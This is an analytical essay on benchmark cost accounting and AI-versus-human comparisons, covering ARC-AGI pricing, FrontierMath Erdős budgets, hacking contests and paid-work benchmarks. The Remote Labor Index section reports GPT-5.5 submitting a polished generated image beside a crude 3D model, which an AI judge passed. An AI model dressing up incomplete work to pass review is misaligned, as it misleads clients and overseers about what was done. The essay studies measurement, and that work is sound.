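Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with its harness on Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. If that accuracy was 54%, each additional solved task cost about $350, because Opus started from a higher score and the harness cost more to run.

A user could save some of this money by running the bare model first and using the harness only on tasks the bare model failed. If the harness solved those tasks at its usual price, the average would be about $22 per task ($0.81 for the bare model, plus $31 for the harness on 69% of tasks). But the user would need a way to recognise failures, and a model that could do that reliably would already have most of what a better harness needs.

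The harness cost 38 times as much per task as the bare model, so some of the 23-point gain may come from extra spending rather than from its design. A fair test would give the bare model the same $31 per task, for example by taking its most common answer from 38 attempts. Deep Think is only a rough substitute for that test, because it isn't simply Gemini 3 Pro with a larger budget. But it cost more than twice as much as Poetiq's system and scored nine points lower, so the harness's design probably did matter.

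### One run at three prices

ARC Prize's December 2024 test of a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 is a good warning that a run's cost in dollars can change long after the run has ended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 hidden tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024. These scores are now only of historical interest.

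The o3 preview wasn't on sale, so it had no price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for the six-sample run on 400 public tasks. That run used 111 million tokens, so the assumed price was about $60 per million. In March 2025, ARC Prize recalculated its costs at the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive model. In December 2025, it recalculated them again at o3-pro's price of $80 per million. The table applies each price to the 33.5 million tokens used in the six-sample run on the hidden tasks.

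| When ARC Prize used the price | Price per million tokens | Bill for 100 tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $2,000 | $20 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $20,100 | $201 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $2,680 | $27 |

The estimates for the 1,024-sample run vary even more. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives $20,000 per task, ARC Prize's page now gives $4,560, and a Tom's Guide headline reads *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. ARC Prize's page still lists $66,772 for the six-sample run on public tasks. That works out to almost exactly $600 per million tokens, so ARC Prize apparently missed that row in the last update.

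The choice of price also affected whether the run counted. ARC Prize accepted the 75.7% score onto its public leaderboard because the run cost less than the $10,000 limit. At the March 2025 price, it would have cost about twice the limit. Nobody could have recalculated the cost if ARC Prize had published only the dollar amount, so organisers should also publish the number of input and output tokens, the price of each, and the date of the price list.

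Even at the lowest of the later prices, the larger run was poor value. It solved 11.8 more tasks out of 100 for an additional $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional task, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. Customers couldn't buy access to the model behind the cheaper result either. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reports that the released model scored 41% on its low setting.

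### Two proofs for $20,000, five for $220,000

A high inference cost is easier to justify when a task is worth more than a grid puzzle. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI models 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them as problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

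Each model had one attempt per conjecture and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any conjectures. Its two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved conjecture.

Epoch AI, which publishes the benchmark, then made further attempts with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports five solved conjectures for more than $220,000 across all attempts, including the original two. The next table shows how often each conjecture was solved.

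| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Someone who reported only the cheapest success on each problem could truthfully claim five solutions for less than $1,600. The fourteen successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of total spending. Much of the rest went on 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, none of which the model solved. Total spending came to about $44,000 per solved problem.

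Two of the five were each solved in only one of three attempts, and both successes would have exceeded the $300 cap. More money and more attempts clearly helped. But Epoch AI varied the budget, the harness and the number of attempts together, so nobody can use these results to predict how much another $100,000 would help.

The cap failed because OpenAI hadn't published a price for Astra, and the harness tracked spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every bill and threw out a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405.

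The recalculation gives the right score under the cap, but it can't undo the effect of incorrect budget readings on the model during the run. When Astra had spent $300, the tool that reported its remaining budget showed about $160. With a correct reading, the model might have started writing up its proof earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this, but judged recalculating the score better than discarding the run.

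The $20,000 also looks like what the run would have cost if the cap had worked. Sixty-five failures at $545 or more each come to at least $35,000. For a model without a published price, a cap in tokens would be safer, because the harness can count tokens without a price.

### What the bill leaves out

None of these bills includes the time people spent designing the harness. If the design cost D dollars and the harness runs on N tasks, the full cost per task is the inference cost plus D/N. The harness that raised GPT-4o's score on the InterCode hacking puzzles took five weeks to build. At $100 an hour, one person working full time would cost $20,000. Spread over 120 tasks, this comes to $167 per task, several times the inference cost of Poetiq's system. Over 100,000 tasks, it comes to $0.20 per task. Poetiq released its code, so later users don't have to pay for the design.

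Failed entries cost money too. If each of the 15,154 submissions to ARC Prize 2025 had used its full $50 of computing, the total would have been about $758,000, more than the $700,000 grand prize that nobody won. The true total is probably lower, since many submissions must have crashed or finished early. The winner's cost of $0.20 per task does not include any of the spending on other submissions.

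Which cost matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that plans to use a harness on thousands of tasks should look at the cost of running it, including on tasks it fails. A mathematician needs a proof only once, so the relevant figure is the total cost of finding it, including failed attempts. When OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems, it gave a cost of about $2,000. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, cautioned that a fair account would add the cost of any failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. In Epoch AI's experiments, successful attempts accounted for only a fiftieth of the spending, so failures could easily make up most of the cost in Astra's case too.

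Organisers also discard runs for technical reasons. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count any attempt that an infrastructure failure ended early. ARC Prize sometimes publishes no result for a reasoning level because of timeouts, and promises to say so when it does. These are reasonable ways to measure a model, but somebody still paid for the tokens, and a user with the same provider may have to pay for similar failures.

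ARC Prize bases its costs on retail prices, which don't show how much computing a run needed. It ignores providers' margins and expenses, so a provider could improve its model's position on a score-cost plot by cutting the price. Retail prices are useful for estimating what a customer would pay, but not for comparing the models' efficiency.

Some customers pay less than the list price. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI took 90% off cached input, which is text it has kept from an earlier request. The A::B winner sent nearly the same 9,000 tokens twelve times, so that discount on the last eleven requests would have cut the bill from $2.76 to about $1.42.

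A cap on inference also leaves contestants free to spend as much as they like on training. ARC Prize sets no limit on the computing or money used to pre-train models on its verified leaderboard. A team can train a model on millions of synthetic puzzles beforehand and get a cheap, accurate run during the test. The plot would then show the model as efficient without counting what the team spent on training.

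### How quickly a cost record dates

ARC Prize claimed in December 2025 that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 had fallen by a factor of about 390 in a year. As Willison reports, ARC Prize compared the o3 preview, which scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task, with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. For scores near 75%, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares $200 per task for the o3 preview with $0.493 for Gemini 3 Pro, a factor of about 400.

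These two factors agree by coincidence, because the $4,500 comes from pricing the preview at about $80 per million tokens and the $200 from pricing it at about $600. At $80, the second comparison would give a factor of about 54. Using the $20,000 estimate from *ARC-AGI-2* in the first comparison would give a factor of more than 1,700. Any trend that starts from the o3 preview depends heavily on the price assumed for it, which nobody ever paid.

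List prices meanwhile rose. OpenAI charged 1.4 times as much per token for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5.1, and Adamczewski and Bloom put Astra's prices at about twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost per result can still fall, because a newer model may need far fewer tokens. The larger o3 run used 57 million tokens per task, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per task and $168 per million output tokens, could have used at most 69,000. The price per token had roughly doubled, but the number of tokens per task had fallen by a factor of more than 800.

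Much of that fall reflects how extravagant the o3 run was, with 1,024 samples per task. Comparing two ordinary models relies less on one extreme experiment. The Decoder's April 2025 report on o3 also says that o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 at about five cents per task, while o1-pro needed about $11 per task for a similar score. o1-pro therefore cost about 220 times as much, though it was exceptionally expensive even when new.

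Costs may also fall faster on a well-known benchmark than on unfamiliar work. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. A model that recognises the format can save money by skipping some of the exploration an earlier model needed, but it won't have that advantage on a new kind of puzzle.

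GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's ARC-AGI-2 record within weeks, at about half the cost. Poetiq then combined its harness with GPT-5.2 and claimed 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, though not yet on the official semi-private tasks. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

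The Erdős results are also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The estimate of $10,000 per solution covered one model in one harness in September and can't be applied to those later proofs. If Epoch AI keeps the $300 cap, the amount of work a model can do within it will change with prices. A rise in the score will then reflect both better mathematics and cheaper inference, and only the token counts will let readers separate the two.

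## Entering AI agents in contests against people

The price of an AI system's answer is easier to judge when people have tried the same task. Hacking contests allow that comparison. In March 2025, Palisade Research used two of them for what is probably the fullest public test of elicitation bounties so far. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams compete to solve security puzzles like those in InterCode-CTF. A team scores by submitting the flag hidden in each puzzle, and ties go to the faster team.

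### Palisade's two contests

Palisade ran the first contest, AI vs. Humans, with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking contests and training. Human teams and autonomous AI agents had 48 hours to solve the same 20 challenges, and Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov report the agents' results.

| Agent | Run by | Solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A start-up | 19 | 20 |
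| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | A leading AI lab | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 66 |

Petrov and Volkov say that four of seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, while Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) puts the count at five of eight AI teams. Both report that no agent solved all 20.

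A week later, Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest. Its 62 challenges were of many more kinds than those in the earlier contest. Only two AI teams took part, entering four agents in total. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two.

### Which teams count as the field

Petrov and Volkov turn the best agent's rank into a percentage in two ways, which give very different impressions.

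| Contest | Best agent's rank | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 20th | top 5% of 403 | top 13% of 158 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | top 10% of 8,129 | top 21% of 3,994 |

More than half the registered teams in each contest solved nothing, and many of them presumably never started. Palisade's weakest agent in Cyber Apocalypse solved 2 of 62 challenges, which put it ahead of about 61% of all registered teams but only about 20% of those that solved at least one.

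Leaving out every team without a solve also excludes teams that worked hard and failed. It would be fairer to count every team that attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box did this for NeuroGrid, a contest it held in November 2025 with separate AI and human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 958 of 1,337 registered human teams and 120 of 156 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams. Counting only teams with a solve would have removed the weaker half of the human teams but only about a quarter of the AI teams.

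Hack The Box says that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges in the AI vs. Humans contest. The best agent came 20th, directly behind them.

### Leaving early

CAI's 859th place is weak evidence of how good it was, because its makers switched it off after three hours of a contest that ran for days. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company that sells CAI, report that it was 22nd when they stopped it, which left the human teams the rest of the contest to overtake it.

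The 22nd place is too flattering, though, because agents can start on many challenges in the first minute, while some human teams haven't logged in yet. In a later contest on industrial control systems, CAI was leading after seven hours but finished sixth. Its makers blame a planned pause at the 24-hour mark, halfway through, but CAI had scored its last points more than three hours before that, apparently because it had run out of challenges it could solve. Organisers should publish each agent's score over time and when its owners turned it off, since the final rank doesn't show whether an agent got stuck or was turned off.

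### An hour of human work

Petrov and Volkov estimate that agents could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. They applied METR's time-horizon method to Cyber Apocalypse. The method did not work for AI vs. Humans because the agents there failed too rarely.

1. Hack The Box measured how long a median participant took from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag. This is the challenge's length.
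2. Petrov and Volkov noted which challenges AI had solved.
3. They fitted a curve to the chance of an AI solve, which falls as challenges get longer, and found the length at which the chance was 50%.

The estimate depends somewhat on whose times are used to measure task length. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives an estimate of 78 minutes using the times of the top 1% of human teams. Petrov and Volkov got similar estimates using other groups.

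Their abstract says that agents "can reliably solve" hour-long challenges, but a 50% chance of success isn't reliable. The human times are also rough, because they leave out everyone who gave up and the clock runs while a participant eats, sleeps or works on something else. A recorded hour may therefore be much less than an hour of work. But CAI's early exit and the faults in Palisade's own agents probably lowered the estimate. Nobody has measured these errors, so the hour is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

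### Who entered, and how much work they did

Palisade expected start-ups that build hacking agents to want the publicity. It invited nine and none accepted.

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Approached Palisade | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 9 | 0 | 1 | CAI |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 | Cyagent |
| Leading AI labs | 2 | 1 | 0 | FCT |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 | Imperturbable, Project S1ngularity |

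Most of the start-ups never replied. Petrov and Volkov suspect that they either already had customers and didn't need to prove anything in public, or preferred to build a reputation in established bug bounty programmes. A later result fits the second explanation. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest on HackerOne in summer 2026, using open models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Entrants there look for flaws in the networks of real banks, airlines and government agencies. An organiser who wants companies to enter may do better to add a prize to a contest that the companies' customers already follow.

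The agents entered by CAI, Imperturbable and Palisade each solved 19 challenges, though the teams put in very different amounts of work. The CAI team had spent about 500 hours on its harness. Imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts for existing agents. Palisade used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, off the shelf and told it to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

The other 483 hours weren't necessarily wasted. Every agent failed the same challenge, so 19 was in effect the maximum score, and the contest couldn't separate a good harness from a very good one. In Cyber Apocalypse, where the agents left many challenges unsolved, CAI solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code solved five.

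The $7,500 was also small compared with the cost of building an agent. At $100 an hour, CAI's harness cost $50,000 to build, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that it won $750. The company had built CAI for its own business, so Palisade got to see it perform for a small fee. That is an excellent bargain for an organiser, but it is available only when a suitable agent already exists. A bounty for a task that no company sells a product for would probably have to be much larger.

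### Did outsiders do better than Palisade?

Petrov and Volkov conclude that bounties may be an effective complement to elicitation by an evaluator's own staff. An evaluator could test this by giving an in-house team and a group of outside teams the same model, tasks and budget, then comparing their best scores. Palisade's contests did not include this comparison, and entrants chose their own models, so a higher score could come from a better model, a better harness or more work.

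Palisade's own entries allow a rough comparison with those of outside teams. In AI vs. Humans, Palisade's best agent and the best outside agent each solved 19 challenges. The outside teams therefore did not raise the top score, although they did show that several teams could reach it. At least two of the four agents that solved 19 used Claude Code, and a third, FCT, was almost certainly Anthropic's own entry, so these results were hardly independent.

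Outsiders did much better in Cyber Apocalypse, by 20 challenges to five. But all 20 came from one team, and Palisade hadn't designed its harness to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. This mismatch doesn't account for the whole difference. Even if all five of Claude Code's solves were among the 21 or so challenges that didn't require a connection, it solved only about a quarter of those. A bounty should guard against this kind of mismatch, but an in-house team could also find it by reading its own logs and then fix it.

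Palisade also chose the tasks in AI vs. Humans with agents in mind. To make entry easy, it restricted them to two kinds of challenge that an agent could solve on its own machine. It aimed for a difficulty at which React&Plan, the harness from its earlier InterCode work, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14 of 20. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would solve at least 14 only about 6% of the time, so the challenges were probably somewhat easier than Palisade intended. Petrov and Volkov write that the AI teams "wildly exceeded" their expectations, but those expectations were based on one older agent and a miscalibrated set of tasks.

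The contests show that a public AI track is a quick and cheap way for an organiser to find out that agents are better than it thought, but not that a crowd gets more out of a model than a competent in-house team does.

### One model in four harnesses

A university contest provided part of the missing comparison. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) wrote 17 new challenges for a 24-hour campus event and ran four harnesses on them, each with three Claude models. The table gives the number of challenges solved.

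| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved as few as 3 challenges or as many as 12, depending on the harness. The choice of harness hardly mattered for Haiku 3.5, the weakest model. An evaluator who used only the Cybench agent would have reported that Sonnet 4.5 could solve 18% of the challenges, so Petrov and Volkov are right that relying on one team's setup is risky.

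But an evaluator can reduce that risk without a bounty. The best run cost $96.32. Based on the average costs that Tang and colleagues report, running all four harnesses with Sonnet 4.5 cost about $285, and Claude Code alone got within one challenge of the best score for about $57. It seems sensible to try the existing harnesses in-house before offering a prize, and to publish the best in-house score when the contest opens. Any improvement on that score can then be attributed to the prize, as long as entrants use the same model.

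The best agent run would have placed second among the human teams. Of the 95 human participants, 41 had agreed to use an AI assistant that the researchers provided. Tang and colleagues found that these participants often limited the assistant's performance by writing poor prompts and leaving out information it needed. The autonomous agents avoided this problem by writing their own prompts.

People could still help an agent that had got stuck. The researchers asked the proprietary agent's developers to return to the five problems it had failed to solve and give it occasional hints. It solved two more, one of them after three interventions, which would have put it first. Contests that allow a person to watch an agent should therefore record every hint.

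### Claude's seven contests in 2025

A model's developer ought to be good at eliciting its capabilities in-house. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025, most of them designed for people. Two of the seven were defence contests, in which teams protect a network while the organisers attack it.

| Contest | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Student defence contest, regional qualifier | – | 10th of 28 |
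| PicoCTF, for high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Student defence contest, regional final | – | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | 0 | – |
| DEF CON qualifier | 0 | – |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Anthropic says Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of the seven contests. For AI vs. Humans, Anthropic gives a field of 161 teams, which is close to Petrov and Volkov's count of teams that solved at least one problem. Thirtieth place is in the top 19% of that field, but it would be in the top 8% of the 403 registered teams.

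The two contests in which Claude solved nothing are among the hardest in the world, and about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing. In Airbnb's contest, Claude started fast and then slowed sharply, as CAI did. Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, then solved two more over the next two days.

Some of the results reflect Anthropic's preparation more than the model. The researcher in charge of AI vs. Humans was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time. During PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher was copying challenges into a chat window, and did far better once it had a Linux machine. In the defence qualifier, the team accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of a tool.

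In the regional final, Claude never managed to log in to one of the servers. The server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters, which filled up the model's memory. The harness then wrote a summary for a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log in. A person would have ignored the animation, and an engineer who saw the logs could have filtered it out.

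So even the company that made the model didn't get its best performance at the first attempt, which supports Petrov and Volkov's case for letting other people try. Other errors favoured Claude. In the qualifier, the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams, and in the final it didn't have to defend physical devices such as security cameras.

### Capture-the-flag contests in 2026

These results are now a poor guide to what agents can do. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reran a set of challenges from an earlier study by RAND, the research organisation where they work. In that study, people who had chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours to work almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, with the 4.6 versions of Sonnet and Opus, solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The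 people had only a chatbot, so both the model and the harness differed, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The $20 may be slightly low because one model saved time and money by building on progress that another had left on the target. To measure the cost of each attempt separately, an organiser has to reset the machines between attempts.

Ordinary contests changed just as quickly. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes BSidesSF, a contest of easy to medium difficulty with a first prize of $1,500. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had automated the whole process. The company's player, working alone, came fifth in 2025 and estimates that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. With a $100-a-month subscription and a one-line prompt, he could solve almost every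 challenge, but not fast enough to reach the top ten.

Agents took longer to succeed at harder contests. In April 2026, Include Security reported that agents on their own still couldn't solve most challenges at events such as DEF CON. At NeuroGrid, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. AI teams overall solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but the ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams.

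It has become hard to find a field of competitors who work without AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, a figure that includes only the agents teams declared. The number of teams that solved every challenge in this annual contest rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Hack The Box warns that the challenges also changed and that the agents may not have caused the high scores, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. Even in 2025, the Include Security player saw ChatGPT open on almost half the screens at BSidesSF, so some of the human teams in Palisade's contests may also have had help.

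Many players think the rankings have lost their meaning. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player from a leading international team argues that open online contests have become pay-to-win, because whoever can afford the most agents solves all the challenges first. He doesn't think the contests measure skill with AI very well either, since anyone can download the necessary harnesses. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono makes a similar complaint about token budgets. His security company, OtterSec, has put up $100,000 for new formats.

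This is partly useful for measuring AI. Petrov and Volkov hoped that AI tracks would eventually need little or no funding, and hundreds of teams now compete to get the best results from models for small prizes and a place on the leaderboard. The winners at BSidesSF also published their agent, which runs several models at once. But an ordinary leaderboard doesn't record which model a team used, what it spent or how much its members helped the AI. An organiser could collect all of this by requiring teams to submit a log and a bill to receive a prize.

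A human baseline now takes more effort to obtain. The Swiss university EPFL (2026) banned language models from the final of its LakeCTF contest, where ten teams competed in person. Such a ban is almost impossible to enforce online. Organisers could give AI agents the same challenges afterwards and compare the results, though ten elite teams are a much narrower sample than the thousands in Cyber Apocalypse.

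Debono would rather remove the maximum score. In a normal challenge, a team either finds the flag or doesn't, so the scores bunch together once agents find nearly all the flags. In a challenge he wrote in June 2026, teams built bots that played a shooting game against one another, and the ranking depended on who won. This format can always separate the entrants, but it only shows who was better that day. Organisers can't compare scores from different years unless they keep some of the old bots as fixed opponents.

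Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can notice an attack and respond. Live defence was still difficult for agents in spring 2026. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic entered as many as 32 agents in a student defence contest against teams of eight and finished seventh out of 11.

AI models may soon beat even a harder test if nobody is defending the network. UK AISI built a simulated company network that was much better protected than its earlier ones, and two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending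 the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended.

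## Scoring AI systems by the money their work would earn

A contest ranks an AI system among whoever happened to enter. Another way to compare AI with people is to give an AI system jobs that clients have already paid somebody to do, and credit it with the price of each job it completes. A system that completes a $50 job and a $300 job scores $350. Three benchmarks from 2025 apply this method to software jobs, security flaws and whole freelance projects.

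### SWE-Lancer: software jobs worth $1 million

In *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,400 software tasks for OpenAI from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The payouts total $1 million. The coding jobs range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. A model's code passes if the software works in end-to-end tests, which run the whole program much as a user would. In other tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses between proposals for a job. It passes if it picks the same one as the original manager.

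The $1 million covers both coding and managerial tasks, and a model can earn some of the managerial money by guessing. If each decision had four proposals, random choices would earn about a quarter of that money. Anyone quoting a total from this benchmark should therefore say how much came from writing code.

When the benchmark launched, Miserendino and colleagues found that the leading models couldn't solve most of the tasks. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported that the model scored 81.4% on the benchmark's public coding tasks, up from 76.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Those tasks had been public for a year, so contamination may account for some of the score. OpenAI reported only a percentage, not the dollar total, so readers can't tell whether the model failed mostly on cheap fixes or on expensive features.

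### BountyBench: forty security flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws in 25 pieces of open-source software, for which bug bounty programmes had paid between $10 and $30,485 each. An agent had to find a flaw without knowing what it was, demonstrate a flaw that the researchers described, or fix one. The researchers credited agents with money for finding and fixing flaws, since real programmes pay for both. A program checked the results and, for example, passed a fix if it removed the flaw and the software still worked.

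Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Agent | Flaws found | Credit for finding | Flaws fixed | Credit for fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 5 | $3,720 | 36 | $14,152 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | 36 | $14,422 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | 35 | $13,862 |
| Custom harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,025 | 24 | $11,285 |
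| Custom harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $1,080 | 18 | $3,832 |
| Custom harness with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | 20 | $4,318 |
| Custom harness with GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | 20 | $4,420 |
| Custom harness with o3 | 0 | $0 | 14 | $3,216 |

These models are now old, and current agents would probably find many more of the flaws. But the table shows that a dollar score depends on the harness as much as any other score does. o3 earned $14,152 for fixes when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and $3,216 when run in the researchers' harness.

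Zhang and colleagues also write that agents completed $69,508 worth of fixes. That figure is the total for all eight agents, so a flaw that every agent fixed counts eight times. The best single agent earned $14,422.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used 240 complete projects, most of them from Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers old work for an average of $41 a project. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work that the freelancer delivered. One asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of it, and another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects took people 29 hours on average and cost $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. (The paper's stated average of $632.60 doesn't fit that total.)

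Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Pairs of judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly everything failed, so they would have agreed often even by chance. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI systems' work becomes more complex.

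The table gives the results at launch.

| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Credited earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 |

By October 2026, Scale Labs, which helps run the benchmark, ranked systems by the share of projects they completed, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 projects), GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50) and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92% (43). The dollar totals are uncertain because projects differ in value. Opus 5.5 would have earned about $31,000 if its 51 projects were worth the average of $600 each, but about $15,000 if their average value was as low as that of the six projects Manus completed.

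The rise from 2.5% reflects better elicitation as well as better models. At first, agents had a budget of $30 per project (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*) and a time limit of one hour (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By mid-2026, they had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The usual budget was $50, but Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model, had $150. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 scored 15.8% in this set-up. Brand and Burnham say that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with the longer time limit and some of the additional software already in place, so newer models probably account for much of the later rise.

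Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude. An organiser who relied on this AI judge could credit a system with two or three times as many projects as clients would accept.

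### When one job outweighs the others

Suppose a benchmark has nine jobs worth $100 each and one worth $5,000.

| System | Jobs completed | Share of jobs | Credited earnings | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The nine small ones | 90% | $900 | 15% |
| B | The large one | 10% | $5,000 | 85% |

System B earns more than five times as much as System A, although it fails nine jobs out of ten. A business with many small jobs would still be better off with A.

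The dollar total is also a less stable measure. If B completed the large job only half the time, its score would be $5,000 on one run and nothing on the next. A standard formula shows how much a total depends on a few large jobs:

effective number of jobs = (sum of prices)² ÷ (sum of squared prices)

The effective number of jobs in a test is the square of their total price divided by the sum of their squared prices. For ten equally priced jobs, it is 10. For nine jobs priced at 100 and one at 5,000, it is 5,900² ÷ (9 × 100² + 5,000²), or about 1.4. If a system has a similar chance of completing each job, luck therefore affects its share of the money about as much as it would in a test with one or two equally priced jobs.

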